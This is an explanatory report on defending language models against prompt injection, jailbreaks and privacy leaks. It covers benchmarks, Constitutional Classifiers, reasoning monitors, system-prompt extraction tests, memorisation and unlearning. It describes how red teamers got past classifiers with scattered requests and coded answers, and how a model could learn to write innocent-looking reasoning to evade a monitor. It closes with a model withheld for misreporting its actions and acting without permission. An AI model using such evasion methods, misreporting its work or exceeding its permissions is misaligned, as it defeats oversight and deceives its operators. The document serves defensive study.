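The last row of the table matters most to anyone who plans to rely on this defence. The adaptive attack uses the model's weights to search for wording that works, and it still succeeds nearly half the time. This attack is realistic here because anyone can download the weights, but it is less realistic for a model whose weights stay private. Chen and colleagues themselves conclude that prompt injection remains unsolved.

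### What SecFid measures

An attack success rate counts a defence as successful whenever the model doesn't obey an injected instruction, whether the model handles the instruction as ordinary text or deletes it. Suppose a user wants product reviews translated into Spanish, and one reviewer has written that readers should ignore all the other reviews. A good translation includes that sentence in Spanish. If the model leaves it out, the user gets an incomplete translation without warning, but the attack success rate is still zero.

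*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces SecFid, a benchmark for telling these outcomes apart. Each of its 1,168 examples contains an inserted question that leaves a different trace in the output depending on whether the model answers it, processes it as text or ignores it. For instance, if the task is to list the universities in a document and the inserted question asks which state Stanford is in, a model that answers the question outputs "California", one that processes it as text includes "Stanford" in the list, and one that ignores it leaves Stanford out. Security is the share of cases in which the model did not answer the question, and fidelity is the share in which it did not ignore it.

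| Llama 3.1 8B | Security | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 50.9% | 92.3% |
| SecAlign | 99.3% | 73.9% |
| Defensive Tokens | 98.1% | 46.3% |

Defensive Tokens places a few specially trained tokens in front of the input and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Its security score is within about a point of SecAlign's, so a buyer who compared only attack success would have no reason to prefer either. But Defensive Tokens drops the inserted text twice as often. The project's web page, *SecFid* (2026), reports results for the 574 examples in which the undefended model had obeyed the inserted question. With SecAlign, the model processed the inserted text correctly in 54% of them and deleted it in 37%, compared with 27% and 60% with Defensive Tokens.

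Chen's group found that Meta-SecAlign succeeded 78.9% of the time when asked to rewrite an imperative sentence without carrying it out, while the undefended Llama succeeded only 19.8% of the time. This result is compatible with the earlier finding, though the two seem to conflict, because a model may handle a command well when the user asks about that specific sentence and still delete one that appears in the middle of a longer document.

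More reasoning doesn't remove the problem. Hermon and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of seven commercial models from none to high. Security rose by 12.6 points on average, but fidelity fell by 0.9. Training aimed at the problem did much better. The researchers trained a SecAlign model to prefer processing the text over ignoring it, and ignoring it over obeying it. On an editing task that the training had not covered, fidelity rose from 46.5% to 83.2% and security stayed above 99%. So the loss of fidelity comes at least partly from what the developers rewarded, though this experiment used only one model.

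SecFid uses fixed, mostly innocuous questions, so its security figures don't estimate how often a real attacker would succeed. Its fidelity figures are useful mainly because the right balance between security and fidelity depends on the application. Suppose keeping a suspicious sentence carries a 2% risk of a hijack, and removing it costs £5. If a hijack could lose a payments agent £1,000, keeping the sentence costs £20 on average, so the agent should remove it. If a hijack only means a translation service has to redo a £20 job, keeping the sentence costs 40p on average, so the service should keep it.

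### NVIDIA's recipe and the Nemotron results

NVIDIA publishes a safety recipe for companies that want to harden an open-weight model themselves. The company first tests whether the model produces harmful content and scans it with Garak, which Red Hat's test harness also uses. It then applies supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, repeats the tests, checks that accuracy hasn't dropped, and adds guardrails for live use. As in Meta-SecAlign, the training replies come from the model itself or a closely related one.

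NVIDIA's stated gains of 6% in content safety and 7% in security are percentage points. The content-safety score rose from 88% to 94%, which halves the failures. That score combines NVIDIA's own test set and judge with an outside benchmark, WildGuardTest. This part of the recipe mainly addresses harmful content, and therefore misuse by the user.

The security score rose from 56% to 63%. This is the share of Garak's tests on which the model performed better than average, not the share of attacks it blocked, so it depends on which other models set the average. NVIDIA reports no measurable loss of accuracy on either measure, but all the figures are its own. The company has since released a broader set of tools with Microsoft and others. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) describes how these tools combine shared evaluations with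 targeted post-training.

In October 2026, Alice announced a larger gain on a narrower problem, indirect prompt injection. AI21, an Israeli AI company, used Alice's training environments to post-train Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open NVIDIA model, by reinforcement learning. According to the announcement, the model's resilience to these attacks rose by 41 points, enough to compete with GPT-6.1 Sol. Alice's *Train and Evaluate Safer, More Capable Agents* describes how such environments are designed. The agent must finish a workflow while resisting instructions that would redirect it. Scoring both is sensible, as SecAlign's 6% on AgentDojo shows.

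The announcement does not name the benchmark, the starting score or the attacks, so outsiders cannot tell how resistant the model became. A gain of 41 points could mean that attack success fell from 45% to 4%, or from 90% to 49%. Matching a leading model may not show much resistance either. In *ENT-IPI Bench*, a study for Alice, Cohen and Segal (2026) tested eight leading models on 147 workplace prompt-injection scenarios, and every model failed in most of them. Alice has not linked the 41 points to that benchmark. It also says that the model kept its "capability intact", but the announcement gives no task scores to support this.

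The same announcement covers Inflection AI, which trained another Nemotron model on Alice's data to reduce flattery and unhealthy attachment in long conversations. The training raised the model's "alignment score" by 30%, with 1.6% unnecessary refusals. Neither result is evidence that a Nemotron model resists jailbreaks.

### Constitutional Classifiers, first version

Anthropic built its best-known filters because refusal training left too many gaps. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) assembled jailbreaks that worked on a model without safety training and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had safety training but blocked only 14% of them.

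The classifiers target universal jailbreaks for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The reasoning is that someone without expertise needs reliable, detailed answers to many questions in a row and can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one. A jailbreak that works nearly every time is therefore much more useful to them than one that works once.

The training begins with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should allow and block. It allows high-school chemistry, for example, and blocks help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training then writes requests and answers in every category. Other software translates and rephrases them and applies known jailbreak techniques, and an attacking model adds new techniques. Contractors supply harmless material so that the classifiers also learn what to allow. If a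 new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the constitution and generate new examples.

This training produces two classifiers. One reads the user's prompt. The other scores the answer as the model writes it, estimating at every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, and stops the answer once the score crosses a threshold. The user can therefore read the answer as it appears instead of waiting for the system to inspect all of it.

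Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took part actively. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate the effort at 4,720 hours (range 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Many of the better attempts exploited the grading, either by rewording requests to sound innocent or by eliciting very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected terms. One apparent success came from a software fault outside the classifiers, which let up to 128 tokens through after the filter had triggered.

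The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial service. Anthropic then trained smaller classifiers with a larger list of permitted topics and a constitution for chemical weapons. These classifiers cut the success of the assembled jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%, raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. Refusals rose more on chemistry questions. The team tested this version only with automated attacks. The thousands of hours of human effort often quoted alongside its low refusal rate went into attacking the prototype.

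### Constitutional Classifiers++

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) described two ways past the older design. An attacker could scatter the parts of a harmful request through harmless material, so that the input filter found nothing to block, or have the model answer in a private code, which an output filter couldn't understand without seeing the prompt. Both methods make the model less capable. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack but only to 49% under another, which suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy even less.

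The remedy is an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. It cut the rate of serious jailbreaks by about half but cost 50% more to run than the older pair. Cunningham's team offset the extra cost with a cascade, in which a cheap classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to an expensive classifier. If the cheap classifier costs a third as much and passes on 10% of traffic, the cascade costs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as sending everything to the expensive one.

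The final system replaces the lightweight classifier with a linear probe. As a model generates each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds up the results to get a harm score, so it reuses computation the model has already done. The team estimates that a probe on the open model Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion.

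Training the probe is difficult because the labels describe whole exchanges. A harmful exchange can open with an innocent paragraph, and penalizing the probe for scoring that paragraph as harmless would make its scores uncertain for every opening. The training therefore gives most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. It also averages scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word doesn't trigger a detection.

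In live use, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the more compute-intensive classifier, and blocking depends on a weighted sum of the two scores. Since the probe uses almost no compute, the total is now roughly 0.055 of the compute needed to send everything to that classifier, an eighth of the 0.43 above.

| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found / red-team queries | Refusals on real traffic |
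|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

A jailbreak counts as serious here if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious jailbreak, after 30 hours of work. None of their attacks got the model to answer all eight questions.

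The reduction in compute is the best-supported result. The table's compute figures compare the classifiers with each other and exclude the model they protect. If the older pair added about 23.7% to the model's compute, as Sharma and colleagues measured, the new system would add less than 1%. This is a rough estimate because the classifiers and the models have changed.

The gain in robustness is less certain because it rests on a single serious jailbreak. At the older pair's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. Chance could easily explain the difference between the final system and the exchange classifier. The protected model also changed between rounds, as did some of the questions and rewards. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and a lot of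 effort.

The usual comparison of refusal rates, 0.38% then and 0.05% now, also overstates the improvement. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older pair for their own comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic. The final system refuses slightly more than either of the intermediate ones. One refusal in two thousand requests is a small burden for most users, but it may fall more heavily on scientists, because the probe on its own flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. All these figures concern one group of weapons and a user who wants to build them, so they don't cover malware or instructions hidden in an email.

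### Monitors that read the model's reasoning

A second model can also monitor the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. If the monitor finds signs of trouble, such as a plan to get round a restriction, it stops the answer or alerts a person. This is especially useful for agents, because each of an agent's actions may look harmless even when the written plan does not.

A monitor that reads the model's reasoning depends on that reasoning being complete and honest, but the text may leave out whatever determined the answer. If a developer also trains the model to avoid setting off the monitor, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while behaving as before. An activation probe avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the model's words, but it outputs only a score, whereas a person can read a suspicious plan in the reasoning and judge it. Monitoring the reasoning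 also costs more than monitoring the answer, since the reasoning is often much longer.

### When layers fail together

Developers often multiply the miss rates of their filters to estimate how well the filters work together. Suppose an input filter misses 10% of attacks, and an output filter, tested separately on the same attacks, also misses 10%. Out of 1,000 attacks, 100 get past the input filter. If the two filters' failures are unrelated, the output filter misses 10 of those 100, so 1% of the 1,000 attacks succeed.

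Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 attacks use a code that neither filter can read, and that the filters catch everything else. Each still misses 10%, but they miss the same hundred attacks, so 10% succeed and the output filter has added nothing. The correct calculation is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{input misses}) \times P(\text{output misses} \mid \text{input missed})$$

The last term is the output filter's miss rate on attacks that got past the input filter. It equals the output filter's overall miss rate only if the two filters fail independently.

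Sharma and colleagues tested Anthropic's first classifiers on a sample of red-team prompts. The attack success rate was about 14% for the safety-trained model alone, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The output classifier therefore missed about a quarter of the attacks that reached it. Its miss rate would probably have been lower in a test on all the attacks, because that test would include the easy ones. Using that lower rate to predict how well the two classifiers work together would have given too good a result.

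Filters that work from different information are less likely to make the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on jailbreak attempts and found that the probe's scores matched a separate classifier's less closely than two separate classifiers' scores matched each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, even though all were trained on similar data.

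The miss rates of a cascade's two stages can't be multiplied together, because the expensive classifier runs only on what the probe flags. The cascade therefore misses every attack that the probe misses, and perhaps some of the rest. If the probe flags 98% of attacks and the classifier catches 90% of those, the cascade stops about 88%. A cascade saves money and avoids needless refusals. Anthropic's probe flags 5.5% of traffic, but the full system refuses less than a hundredth of that.

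Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a test in which injections succeeded against Claude Opus 5 on 0.2% of single attempts and within fifteen attempts in 2.0% of cases. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of fifteen would succeed about 3% of the time. The lower figure suggests that injections almost always fail in some scenarios and succeed easily in others, so an attacker gains less from retrying the same target than if the attempts were independent.

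## Finding and reducing leaks of private data

A model can leak private data in at least four ways, but testing services such as aiXamine often report privacy as a single result. These leaks harm different people, and a remedy for one often doesn't reduce the others.

### Four kinds of leak

Take a hospital that fine-tunes a model on old patient letters. It writes a database password into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation and that users normally don't see. It also lets the model search current records and read staff email. This assistant can leak data in all four ways:

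- The model may have memorised a patient's letter and reproduce it.
- An outsider may work out that a particular person's letter was in the training set, even if the model never reveals what the letter said. This is membership inference, and here it would reveal that the person was a patient.
- A user may talk the model into revealing the password.
- The model may pass on a record that it has just looked up, because it misjudged who was asking or because an email contained a hidden instruction.

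| Leak | Who is harmed | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised training text | The people it describes, or its author | Whoever trained or fine-tuned the model |
| Membership inference | People whose presence in the dataset is sensitive | Whoever trained the model or runs the database |
| Secret in the system prompt | The business that runs the assistant, and perhaps its customers | That business |
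| Documents and messages within reach | The user, and anyone the documents mention | The business that decides what the model can reach |

If the hospital retrained the model without the letters, the password would be as exposed as before.

Researchers have studied these leaks very unevenly. In *Position*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from the previous decade and found that 92% dealt with memorisation or with cryptographic protection for chats. The remaining 8% covered three problems: leaks through agents, models that infer facts about a person, and models that piece together scattered public information. The last two differ from the hospital's leaks. A model that infers a stranger's home town from the way they write hasn't revealed a stored record, so cleaning its training data won't necessarily help.

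Data can also move from one row of the table to another. By September 2025, according to Mireshghallah and Li, all the major providers trained on consumers' chats unless the user opted out. A message typed today may therefore become training text for a later model.

### Measuring memorisation

The standard test, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), uses passages of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) known to be in the training data. Testers give the model the first 50 tokens and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly. This yes-or-no result misses secrets that the model has only partly memorized, and an attacker who can make many guesses could still use that partial knowledge.

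Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, dealt with this by planting secrets of their own. They inserted a random string, or "canary", into the training data and trained the model as usual. Then they compared the probability that the model gave to the canary with the probabilities it gave to all the other strings they could have planted. Their measure is called exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2(\text{number of possible secrets}) - \log_2(\text{rank of the planted secret})$$

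The rank is the secret's place in the list of possible strings, ordered from most to least probable. There are $10^9$ possible nine-digit numbers, and $\log_2(10^9)$ is about 29.9. If the planted number ranks first, the second term is $\log_2(1) = 0$, so the exposure is 29.9, the highest possible value. If it ranks thousandth, the exposure is 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9. Each extra point halves the number of guesses an attacker working down the list needs. A model that had learned nothing about the number would rank it at random, which gives a median exposure of 1.

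The maximum exposure depends on the number of possible values. For a four-digit PIN it is about 13.3, so an exposure of 13 would be alarming for a PIN but much less so for a nine-digit number.

Carlini and colleagues planted one nine-digit number in five megabytes of financial news. The model trained on that text ranked the number first, at about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed by a single digit. Simply letting the model complete the sentence would still not have revealed the number, because the model's most probable first digit was 0 and the number began with 2. Exposure therefore doesn't measure how likely a model is to output a secret. For this reason, *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which applies the same formula to fine-tuned language models, measures actual recovery separately.

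The method is most useful for choosing how to train a model. Carlini and colleagues compared two models of almost identical accuracy and found that they could extract a canary inserted nine times from only one of them. They also tested Smart Compose, Google's feature for completing sentences in emails, which was trained on millions of users' messages. Even a canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, which made it about a thousand times more likely than a random phrase but still far from the phrase the model rated most likely.

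A client who buys a finished model can't run this test, because someone has to plant the canaries before training. The client can only try passages that it knows or suspects were in the training data, and it has to guess which ones were unless the developer helps.

### What recent models have memorised

By 2023, researchers had extracted training text from early versions of ChatGPT with a simple attack. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) examines memorisation of 200 books across 14 models. Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B appeared to have memorised most of several books, and some of them completely, but memorisation of other books was generally low.

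Ahmed and colleagues then tested four commercial services with their safeguards in place. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book, nearly word for word, through Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% through Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% through Grok 3 and 4.0% through GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok needed no jailbreak. Claude needed 258 jailbreak attempts, while GPT-4.1 needed 5,179 and then stopped after the first chapter. These are the best results for each service under different settings, so they can't be used to rank the four. Most of the experiments, which covered eleven books in copyright, recovered 10% or less. All four models have since had successors, but the study shows that a model's refusal to recite a book isn't evidence that it lacks the text.

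A famous novel is a poor test case for leaks of private phone numbers, because copies and quotations of it appear all over the web. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested whether three multilingual models would reproduce email addresses and phone numbers from their training data. They gave the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, the text that came just before each one. It produced the correct email address 1.08% of the time and the correct phone number 0.23% of the time.

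Most of those successes were weak evidence of memorisation. If a prompt contains "Anna Berg" and her employer's web address, a model can guess her email address without ever having seen it. Luo and colleagues therefore measured the longest run of characters shared by the prompt and the answer, as a fraction of the answer's length. This overlap averaged 0.90 for correct email addresses and 0.50 for wrong ones. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. When the researchers counted only prompts with little overlap, the success rate fell to almost zero in all 32 languages.

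A correct guess still reveals Anna Berg's address to a stranger, but deleting her from the training data wouldn't prevent it. Canaries avoid the ambiguity over whether a model guessed or memorised the data, because a random number can't be guessed from the words around it. The study's models are also small by current standards, and Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, found that extraction increases with model size and with repetition in the training data. It is reasonable to expect a large model to memorise a politician's office number that appears on thousands of pages, but it may have memorised other people's numbers too.

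### Membership inference

A simple membership attack guesses that a record was in the training set if the model predicts it unusually well. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tested this attack on an image classifier, using equal numbers of records that were in the training set (members) and records that were not. The attack was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for the 1% of records that looked most like members, which is worse than random guessing. It was good at recognising non-members, but identifying them harms nobody.

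They argue that testers should instead report the true-positive rate (the share of members the attack identifies) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly flags), such as 0.1% or 0.001%. The simple attack identified no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

For example, a model might be trained on the records of a clinic that treated 1,000 of a city's million adults. One attack flags 60% of the patients and 40% of everyone else, or 600 patients and 399,600 other people. Fewer than 0.2% of the people flagged were patients, so an employer or a blackmailer would learn almost nothing from the result. A second attack flags only 1% of patients but just 0.001% of everyone else. That is ten patients and about ten others, so each person flagged has about an even chance of having been a patient. The second attack is much more dangerous, but on a balanced test (half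 patients, half not) it would be only 50.5% accurate, compared with 60% for the first.

Strong attacks that test whether a record was in a language model's training data take a lot of computation, because they compare the target with many similar models trained with and without that record. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 such models, with up to a billion parameters, for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). They mainly measured AUC, the probability that the attack gives a random record from the training data a higher score than a random record from outside it, so 0.5 is guessing. The AUC stayed below 0.7 under ordinary training conditions. It rose from 0.620 to 0.744 for one small model when they halved the dataset and trained on it twice.

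Those results are fairly reassuring for people whose data appears once in a huge training set, but less so for the hospital, which may train on a few thousand letters several times. AUC is also an average, so a low value doesn't rule out an attack that identifies a few people with confidence. And because Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between membership inference and extraction, an extraction test that finds no leaks doesn't show that the model resists membership inference.

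The same attack also works against a database that a model searches, because an answer tends to resemble a document more closely if that document is in the database. Makhlouf and colleagues recommend that businesses with such systems prioritize membership tests. This leak is easier to fix, since the hospital can delete a document from a database in a moment but not from a model's weights.

### Cleaning the training data

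A developer can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates and personal details before training. An experiment by Carlini and colleagues gives strong support for removing duplicates. They planted a canary in the training data of a translation model. After one insertion, the canary was about 1,000 times more likely than chance, and after four, the model had memorised it completely. Deduplication still leaves one copy, though, which was enough to cause the 1,000-fold increase in that experiment. Software that removes exact duplicates may also keep two pages that give the same home address in different words.

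Filters can remove only the personal details they detect. They can find most email addresses by their format, but not a paragraph about a neighbour's illness. *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's report on a model designed for privacy, describes filters that remove "certain personal information" from the training data of its Gemma models. Google still detected some memorised text in every Gemma model that relied on ordinary training, though less in the newer ones.

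### Differential privacy and VaultGemma

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the trained model. Training is partly random, so the same data can produce slightly different models. Let $M$ be the training procedure, $D$ and $D'$ two datasets that differ in one record, and $S$ any set of possible results. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every $S$,

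$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives stronger protection. The number $\delta$ (delta) is a tiny allowance for results that break the limit set by $\varepsilon$.

Differential privacy changes how a model learns from each batch of examples. Normally, each example pushes the weights in some direction, and training applies the average push. Differential privacy caps the size of each example's push and adds random noise to the total. One unusual example can then move the weights only slightly, and the noise hides most of that movement. VaultGemma used batches of about 518,000 passages because a large batch makes the noise small compared with what the examples have in common.

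Google trained VaultGemma, a billion-parameter model, with differential privacy from the start, using $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$. Adding one passage to the training data can therefore make any result at most about 7.4 ($e^2$) times as likely. This also limits membership inference, so an attack that wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members can identify at most about 0.74% of members. When Google tested about a million training passages with the 50-token method, it found no memorisation, even allowing for small differences in wording.

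The guarantee covers a single passage of 1,024 tokens, not all the data about a person. Google's sampling could include a document up to seven times, and each repeated passage counts as a separate record. For seven identical passages, the standard calculation multiplies epsilon by seven, which raises the factor $e^{\epsilon}$ in the guarantee to $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million. The model may still not have memorised such a passage, but the guarantee is then too weak to be useful. The same applies to someone whose address appears on dozens of pages.

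The protection also costs a lot of quality:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (likely endings) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Google says VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Some of the gap with Gemma 3 may come from VaultGemma's older design and training recipe. Still, one would expect a large loss in general knowledge, because training can't distinguish an obscure historical date from a private phone number if each appears only once. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also found VaultGemma less accurate in free-form writing. Its factual score was 43.2% on AI topics and 39.5% on science, compared with 51.9% and 50.4% for Gemma 3.

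Using differential privacy only for fine-tuning takes less computation than using it throughout training. That could suit the hospital, whose patient letters are added at this stage, but it does not protect personal data that the original developer used. Google's team warns that calling such a model "private" can give a false sense of security.

### Unlearning and recovery

People sometimes ask for their data to be removed after a model has been trained. Retraining the model without that data would be the most thorough solution, but it is usually too expensive. Unlearning is meant to make the existing model behave as if it had never been trained on the data, while preserving everything else it learned.

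*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three levels of success in removing information from a model. At the lowest level, the model stops giving the information in response to ordinary questions. At the next, the traces of the information inside the model become weaker. At the highest, the information disappears from both the outputs and the model's internals. Most methods that work by further training reach only the lowest level, so someone may still be able to get the information by asking differently.

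*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) reports that models with high scores on standard forgetting tests can still reveal the information they were meant to forget when someone rephrases the question or sets up a role-play. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) examines what an auditor with access to the model itself can recover. Storing the weights at lower precision, which earlier work had found to restore forgotten data, recovered little on its own. Changing how the software selects each next word recovered far more, although it recovered nothing in some training settings.

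*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) proposes JensUn, which may be a better method, and tests it by retraining the model on part of what it had forgotten. After 1,000 steps on two of five topics, the model answered 9 of 60 questions about the other three. Lowering the precision of the weights recovered nothing. The developers ran these tests themselves, on facts rather than personal records, but 9 of 60 is a low recovery rate for this kind of attack.

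A client who pays for unlearning should therefore ask for the results of recovery attempts as well as the standard forgetting score. Suppression may be enough for a hosted model, where users can only type questions, but it is a weak basis for publishing the weights.

### Secrets in the system prompt

The third kind of leak has a simpler solution. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) tested it with more than 20,000 attacks against nine configurations. The researchers put three secrets, including an access token, in the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second copy of the model then attacked it, making ten attempts per round and revising its approach based on the replies. The researchers scored each reply from 0 to 1, with each secret worth 0.3, so a score of 0.9 normally meant that all three had leaked.

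| Defence | Round in which the score reached 0.9 |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Screening of the user's input | 39 |
| Security rules in the prompt | 49 |
| Tags around the user's text | 84 |
| Ranked instructions | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the prompt | 277 |
| All defences except the output filter | Not in 500 |
| Output filter alone | Not in 500 |
| All defences together | Not in 500 |

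Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. An output filter is ordinary software that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt, and Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on it. The stack of defences without an output filter leaked in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but it revealed only fragments of the instructions and never a secret, which is a better result than their summary suggests.

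The table also supports running long tests. After 25 rounds, the defence with rules before and after the prompt had leaked nothing worse than a phrase, so a client who stopped testing then would have thought it nearly perfect.

The filter's result of zero leaks needs more caution. Deep and colleagues counted leaks by searching replies for the secrets and for phrases from the prompt, which is nearly the same check that the filter performs. If a reply had spelled out the token letter by letter or put it into a code, both checks would have missed it, as they acknowledge. The result shows that no attacker could stop the filter from blocking an exact match, but it doesn't show that the secrets never got out. The number of attacks is also unclear. The paper describes six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000. Most of the team also work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

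With their usual safety settings but no added defences, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all three secrets within 10 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took up to 300. But each model attacked itself, so Claude's slower result could be partly because it is a weaker or more reluctant attacker.

The best remedy is to keep secrets out of the prompt, as Deep and colleagues recommend. The hospital can store the password in separate software that searches the database and returns only the result, so the model has no password to reveal.

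### Personal data in free text

The hospital can't solve its other problems the same way, because the assistant needs patient records to do its job. An output filter doesn't fully solve them either. Deep and colleagues didn't test one on personal data, and theirs searched for a short list of exact strings. Nobody has a complete list of the personal details that a model absorbed in pre-training. Even for its own records, the hospital could list names and phone numbers but not every sentence that might disclose a diagnosis. If a record contains "began chemotherapy on 3 March" and the model outputs "he has been having cancer treatment since the spring", a filter would have no shared string to match.

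The hospital could block anything that looks like a phone number, but then the assistant couldn't give out the hospital's own switchboard number. A second model could check the meaning of each reply, as the classifiers against harmful requests do. It would catch some paraphrases but also make mistakes, which attackers could try to exploit.

Whether a reply is a leak also depends on who receives it. A patient's phone number is the right answer when her nurse asks for it, but a leak when a visitor does. A filter that checks only the reply can't distinguish the two cases because the words are identical.

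For records that the model looks up, the hospital can check permission before the model sees anything. If the assistant can open only the records its user may open, a visitor's request returns nothing, however it is worded. When a nurse is using the assistant, an instruction hidden in an email could still make the model forward one of her patients' records. To prevent that, the hospital also has to restrict where the assistant can send data, for example by allowing messages only to staff who may already see the record. Neither restriction protects the old letters that the model learned during fine-tuning, so the hospital has to decide beforehand whether it needs to train on them.

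## Governance controls around a hardened model

A governance control is a rule about who may use, change or release a model, or what the company must record. A technical safeguard acts on a request or an answer, such as a classifier that blocks a paragraph. "Only verified security firms may use this version" is a governance control, although the company needs login software to enforce it.

Some guidance uses "safeguard" for both model hardening and governance controls. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government body that tests AI models, lists system safeguards (which stop people with access to a model from getting harmful behaviour from it), access safeguards (which stop people from getting access) and maintenance safeguards (which keep the protections working over time). Refusal training is a system safeguard, while most governance controls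 are access or maintenance safeguards.

### What each control stops

Identity checks help with dual-use requests because refusal training can't tell which users are legitimate. A bank's security engineer and an extortionist might each ask a model to find an exploitable flaw in the same server software. With tiered access, the engineer gets full help after proving where she works, and everyone else, including the extortionist, gets a version that refuses. But a check confirms only who someone is. A dishonest employee of the bank would pass it, and so would an intruder using the engineer's account.

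Refusal training doesn't track failed attempts, so an extortionist can fail two hundred times and keep trying. If the company logs suspicious requests, it can spot the pattern across conversations and ban the account. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that combines bans with identity checks, because a ban matters only if a new account is hard to get. Suppose finding a jailbreak takes 40 hours and gets eight accounts banned. If each new account takes ten minutes to get, the bans add 80 minutes. If each takes five hours, they add 40 hours. Bans don't help against a jailbreak that also gets past the monitor, because it leaves no suspicious record. The logs also contain private conversations, so the company has to limit who can read them.

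A release threshold is a rule, set in advance, that a model with a certain ability may not be released until its safeguards are good enough. Withholding the model prevents outsiders from misusing it even if its refusals can be bypassed. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a system with "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet legal requirements, divides abilities into tiers. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches tier 2 when it can meaningfully help someone with only a basic technical background. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

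OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, which quotes the company's head of safety systems, reports that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Those are alignment faults, so the decision is evidence that OpenAI will stop a release, but weaker evidence that it would stop one over a jailbreak.

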